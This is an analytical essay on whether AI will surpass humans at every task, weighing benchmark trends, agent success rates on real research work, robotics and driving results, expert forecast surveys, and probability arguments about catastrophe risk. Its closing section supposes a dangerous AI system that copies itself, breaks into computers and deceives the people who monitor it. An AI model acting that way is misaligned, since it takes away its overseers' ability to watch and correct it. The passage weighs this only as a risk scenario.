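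The tasks also differ from ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences. A computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few can be ruined by a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because a model that can do a week of well-defined programming can do something employers pay for. But he is right that we can't assume models have the same time horizon on other kinds of work.

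### Work without an answer key

OpenAI's internal figures indicate how large the difference between performance on benchmarks and on real work can be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, complete real research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By this measure, agents in October still failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, while on METR's benchmark the 50% success mark was at tasks of about 40 hours.

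Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have badly overestimated AI. If a 40-hour horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 20 months. Naam writes that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than such projections imply.

His point about the level is convincing, but OpenAI's figures don't show that progress has stalled. In October its agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they did in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle at the March success rate more than doubled in seven months. The estimates are OpenAI's own, and the tasks researchers give the agents may have changed over the period.

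The results also vary with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents remain weak at planning experiments and at research judgement, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

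METR tested models' judgement directly in its November report. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

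Kirgis and colleagues had reported a similar finding in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and authors may be hard on a rival treatment of their own question, but the failures fit the pattern in METR's tests and OpenAI's records.

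These results favour the sceptics most. They are what one would expect if machines are bad at judging what matters, but a more modest explanation is how the models were trained. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to judge answers, which exists for programming and mathematics but not for research planning, so developers have been able to train models intensively on exactly the tasks where they now do well. The results so far are compatible with both explanations. If the first is right, the weakness will last, but if the second is right, it should shrink as developers find better ways to reward good judgement.

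### Has progress slowed?

Dettmers argued that hardware would soon stop improving, and Thorstad argued that ideas get harder to find. Neither claim implies that AI had to slow down by 2026, but a clear slowdown would have supported them. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and published its findings in November. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. It found no sign of a serious bottleneck ahead.

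People still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the factor of 1.9 for progress as a whole. Either they overestimated its help, or much of what determines progress doesn't speed up when individual researchers do, which would fit Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. The 1.9 is also a rate of gain on benchmarks, measured with Anthropic's own version of an index, so it is biased towards tasks that a computer can score.

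### Robots and cars

Physical skill has improved more slowly. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams trained a simulated robot to do 50 household jobs in virtual homes. They could use 10,000 recordings of people steering the same robot through the jobs. Ilia Larchenko and colleagues won with a score of 26%, including credit for partly finished jobs. People could do the jobs with that robot, so the low score was not due to its body. The result is about a year old, so it doesn't show what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

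Driving is the main exception. In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues at the self-driving car company Waymo compared the crash rate of its driverless cars over 56.7 million miles with that of human drivers in the same areas. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries, but there were so few of these crashes that the true reduction could be anywhere from 39% to 99%. Waymo was also assessing its own product, and its cars operate only in selected cities. Still, city streets fit much of Landgrebe and Smith's description of a complex environment, and the cars drive there safely even though nobody has proved that they always will.

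The contrast between the two cases supports a forecast that machines will learn physical skills late because recordings of them are scarce. It gives little support to the claim that machines can't learn these skills, since the company that could afford to collect data from tens of millions of miles of driving produced a car that drives well.

### The predictions and the results

| Prediction | Result | What the result leaves open |
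|---|---|---|
| Machines will fail in games with unfamiliar rules | On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September in the Standard harness, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features | Situations whose rules change or whose goals nobody has fixed |
| Machines will fail on material absent from their training | GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems on a fixed budget, and 5 with more attempts | How new the ideas in the proofs are, and whether machines can find good questions |
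| Machines will fail at long tasks | METR's 50% horizon reached about a working week, mostly on software tasks that a computer can score | Reliability well above 50%, and messier work, where OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks |
| Machines will lack judgement in open-ended work | METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, and authors rejected both results in Kirgis and colleagues' study | Whether the weakness is permanent or comes from a lack of good training signals |
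| Progress will slow down | Anthropic's models gained on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | Whether gains on benchmarks carry over to other work, and whether bottlenecks appear later |
| Machines will fail at physical skills | The best entry scored 26% on simulated housework in 2025, while Waymo's cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers | How fast robots improve once developers have enough recordings of physical work |

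## What "all tasks" requires, and the probabilities experts give

By late 2026 machines were far better at some kinds of work than at others. A sceptic can accept the machines' successes and still predict that no machine will surpass people at everything, but how safe that prediction is depends on what "everything" covers. AI Myths points out that if beating people at one thing were enough, a pocket calculator would already be superintelligent, and so would a drug-sniffing dog. If a machine had to win at every task, one person who did one thing better would disqualify it. Bostrom's phrase, "practically every field", is close to this strict standard but allows a few exceptions.

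### Many abilities and no single scale

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, which different animals combine in different ways. He says people wrongly picture it as a single quantity, like loudness, that engineers can keep turning up. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody can therefore rank a parrot, a dolphin and a horse on a single scale, and Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

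He is probably right that no single scale exists, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Write a machine's abilities as a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ and those of the best humans as h₁, h₂, ..., hₙ. The machine surpasses people at everything if:

aᵢ > hᵢ for every i

The "all tasks" condition compares performance on each task separately, without combining different abilities into one score. An Olympic decathlete beats a six-year-old at all ten events, so we can tell who is better without using the points system.

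Kelly's better argument is that design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be the best possible in every respect, just as a Swiss army knife does many jobs but none of them very well. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects thinking machines to follow the same pattern, so that "no one entity will do all we do better".

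Trade-offs of this kind apply when resources are fixed. A current phone is a better camera, map and calculator than the separate devices most people owned in 1990, because its parts improved by more than what was lost by combining them. A general machine could likewise lose to a specialised machine at every task and still beat every person. Software is also easier to combine than cranes and ovens. A program can pass a chess position to a chess engine and report the engine's move as its own answer. Kelly might object that such a program is a society of minds and not one entity, but he describes the human mind as a society of minds too.

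He also wrote in 2017 that he could find no measure of AI performance that doubled at regular intervals. METR's time horizon is now such a measure, although only for tasks that a computer can score.

### Are people generalists?

Yann LeCun, Goldfeder and their colleagues make the related claim that human intelligence is itself specialised. AI Myths quotes François Chollet, who agrees that "the intelligence of a human is specialized in the problem of being human."

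Suppose, for example, that someone scrambles the pixels of every photograph in the same way, moving the top left pixel to one fixed place, the next pixel to another, and so on. The pictures still contain all their original information, but a person sees only noise. A simple network that connects every pixel to every unit in its first layer learns the scrambled pictures as well as the originals, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours.

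The optic nerve from each eye has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the nerve can carry 2 to the power of 1,000,000 patterns, a number with about 300,000 digits. The number of possible rules for sorting those patterns into two groups is 2 raised to that number. A brain with 10¹⁵ synapses that each store five bits can be in at most 2 to the power of 5 × 10¹⁵ states, so it could learn practically none of these rules.

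The claim is therefore correct, but it implies that superintelligence is easier to reach. Bostrom's definition compares machines with people on the tasks people do, so the narrower human intelligence is, the fewer tasks a machine has to master. LeCun's argument counts against a machine that could solve every possible problem, which is a far more demanding standard.

### A hundred tasks at 99 per cent

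Suppose "all tasks" means 100 tasks, and machines have a 99% chance of eventually mastering each one. If the tasks are independent, so that success at one tells us nothing about success at another, the chance of mastering all of them is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Someone who is almost certain that AI can do each individual task should then expect it to fail at one or more of them, but allowing ten exceptions changes the result completely.

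| Chance of mastering each task | Chance of mastering all 100 | Chance of mastering at least 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 58% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 99% | 37% | over 99.99% |

But abilities aren't independent. Kelly calls the components of thinking "co-dependent". A machine that reads well has an advantage in law, medicine and history, and the same training methods have improved both programming and mathematics. If the 100 tasks form ten groups of ten, and the machine masters either all or none of each group, the chance of mastering everything rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If all 100 tasks depend on the same discovery, and nothing else, the chance is 99%. If succeeding at 99 tasks always meant failing at the remaining one, it would be zero. A 99% chance for each task is compatible with any of these totals, so the 37% figure depends entirely on assuming independence.

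A sceptic can make a stronger case by naming one very hard task than by counting many fairly easy ones, because the chance of mastering every task can't exceed the chance of mastering the hardest. Someone who gives machines a 5% chance of ever judging which research questions are worth asking must give them at most a 5% chance of mastering all tasks. Research judgement is a reasonable choice because AI systems did worst at it in 2026. But the sceptic still has to defend the 5%, and those poor results are weak support because developers could hardly train the systems for that task.

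A long list of tasks is also a better reason to expect delay than to expect failure. Suppose AI has yet to master 100 tasks, and each decade it has an even chance of mastering each remaining one, independently of the others. The chance that it has mastered all 100 is about 4% after fifty years, 46% after seventy and 91% after a hundred. The last task takes a long time, but it could remain unmastered forever only if the chance of mastering it fell to zero or kept shrinking fast enough.

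### How far four premises can go

The argument from the brain has the same structure, because it works only if all four of its premises are true: that AI copies only the brain's surface, that general intelligence depends on what is missing, that machines won't acquire it, and that no other route leads to superhuman ability. If each premise has an 80% probability given that the earlier ones are true, the probability that all four are true is only about 41%, whether or not the premises are independent. To reach 95%, each would need a probability of nearly 99%.

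The 41% is not a forecast. It is the chance that this particular argument is sound, and superintelligence might fail to arrive for some other reason, such as a lasting ban, a war or an obstacle nobody has thought of. Let r be the chance that it never arrives even though the argument fails. Then:

P(never) = 0.41 + 0.59 × r

If r is 30%, the total is 59%. A total of 95% would require an r of about 92%, and someone that confident without the argument hardly needs it. A reader who gives the first premise 90% and each of the others an even chance gets only 11% from the argument. (The arithmetic is just as hard on optimists. Chalmers's three premises at 80% each give his conclusion about 51%.)

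### What researchers think of present methods

Many experts share the sceptics' doubts about today's AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report by 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not only the language models named in the headline.

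The sample was 67% academic, and about a fifth of the respondents were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The panel finished its work in early 2025, so the answers predate the systems of 2026.

The question was about whether scaling will suffice, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect researchers to find the missing idea within five years. Some respondents did seem to have another approach in mind. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of an AI's techniques would need to be symbolic, meaning that they manipulate explicit symbols by rules, for it to reason at a human level. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI also says there are "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to agents that perform at the human level or beyond.

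### Dates for every task

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers since 2016 about a milestone much closer to superintelligence. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what people will adopt. The definition doesn't require a single machine to do everything, or any machine to be much better than the best human.

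In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave this milestone an even chance by 2061. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and researchers gave that an even chance by 2098. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors had found a similar gap in the 2023 round, when 2,778 researchers gave dates of 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The gap makes little sense, because machines that do every task better than workers can also do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts such effects of wording among the main weaknesses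 of expert surveys. A sceptic could quote 2098 and an optimist 2042 from the same survey. But a 50% chance, even by the later date, is much higher than "very unlikely" suggests.

The sample has problems too. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of the replies. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less. People who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to enter the field.

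The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel included "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. A system could fall short on one task in ten and still qualify, so this is a much easier target than "all tasks".

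The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The 20% left over from the experts' 80% covers both the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century and the chance that it does but the panel doesn't agree that it has.

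Predicting what a panel will say differs from predicting what will happen, and the Forecasting Research Institute had to revise an earlier report because of confusion between the two, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The experts disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. They add that most forecasts fall far short of warnings from the heads of AI companies that superintelligence is imminent. Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports an autumn 2023 poll in which 231 experts were almost evenly split on whether AGI would exist by 2040.

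### Does any survey call superintelligence very unlikely?

None of these surveys finds a majority who think superintelligence itself very unlikely, but most of them don't include a question about it. One that does, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), dates from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents to suppose that machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and then to say how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years.

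The median answer was 75%. About two thirds of the respondents came from conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, which probably attract believers. Among 29 respondents from a list of the most cited AI researchers, the median was 50%. Both figures are conditional on human-level machines existing, so they can't serve as overall probabilities of superintelligence.

The surveys therefore support a sceptic who doubts present methods or expects a long wait, but not the claim that most experts think superintelligence will never come.

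### How earlier forecasts turned out

Even if experts agreed, their agreement would be weak evidence, because forecasts about AI have been badly wrong in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More recently, forecasters underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

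In spring 2026 the institute's median expert expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before the survey closed an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the rise expected for the year had come with more than seven months left, though that didn't prove the forecast wrong. Both examples concern tests with clear scoring, where AI has improved faster than in ordinary work, so they don't show that forecasts for every task are too late.

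The even-chance date in the AI Impacts surveys came 19 years closer in eight years, which is a different reason for caution. Forecasters who expect to move their date earlier again next year already have a reason to do so now. But there have been only four rounds, and the respondents were not the same each time.

Fisher and Severini doubt that technical knowledge helps much with such questions. They think the disagreement rests largely on beliefs about history and how technology changes, and people who design neural networks have no special authority on either. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and called himself "mildly depressed". This is a good reason to distrust both precise dates and confident predictions of "never".

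### Harm without superiority at every task

A low chance of superintelligence reduces the risk of catastrophe only so far as the catastrophe depends on superintelligence. Writing S for its arrival and C for a catastrophe caused by AI:

P(C) = P(S) × P(C given S) + P(not S) × P(C given not S)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% with superintelligence and 2% without it. A reader who gives superintelligence a 50% chance gets a 6% chance of catastrophe (5% + 1%). A reader who gives it a 1% chance gets about 2.1% (0.1% + 1.98%). The first reader thinks superintelligence is fifty times as likely as the second does, but catastrophe only about three times as likely.

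The second term is above zero because doing harm takes far fewer abilities than doing everything. NotPetya, a malicious program that spread in 2017, caused roughly $10 billion of damage with no intelligence. Suppose a dangerous system needs five skills, including breaking into computers, copying itself and deceiving the people who monitor it. If it has a 90% chance of having each skill, and the chances are independent, the probability that it has all five is 59%, compared with 0.003% for 100 skills.

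Some sceptics reply that an AI catastrophe requires a long series of conditions, and that it won't happen if any one of them isn't met. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI can already do harm, especially in the wrong hands, and that the danger grows as systems improve. This weakens the idea that disaster can happen in only one way, but it doesn't show that the other ways lead to anything as bad as extinction.

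Experts give high probabilities of harm from AI, though these depend on how much harm is counted. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In that study, either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, and the financial threshold is much lower.

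AI Impacts also asked about the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports a median answer of 10% and an average of 18.3% in the latest round. The question didn't require superintelligence, so the answers don't show how much of the risk respondents thought depended on it.

The tasks that machines can't do may still offer some protection. A system that couldn't keep power stations and chip factories running would need people to run them, which would give it a reason not to kill everyone. This protection would weaken as robots improved, and it wouldn't stop a person from using a narrow but powerful system to cause mass deaths.
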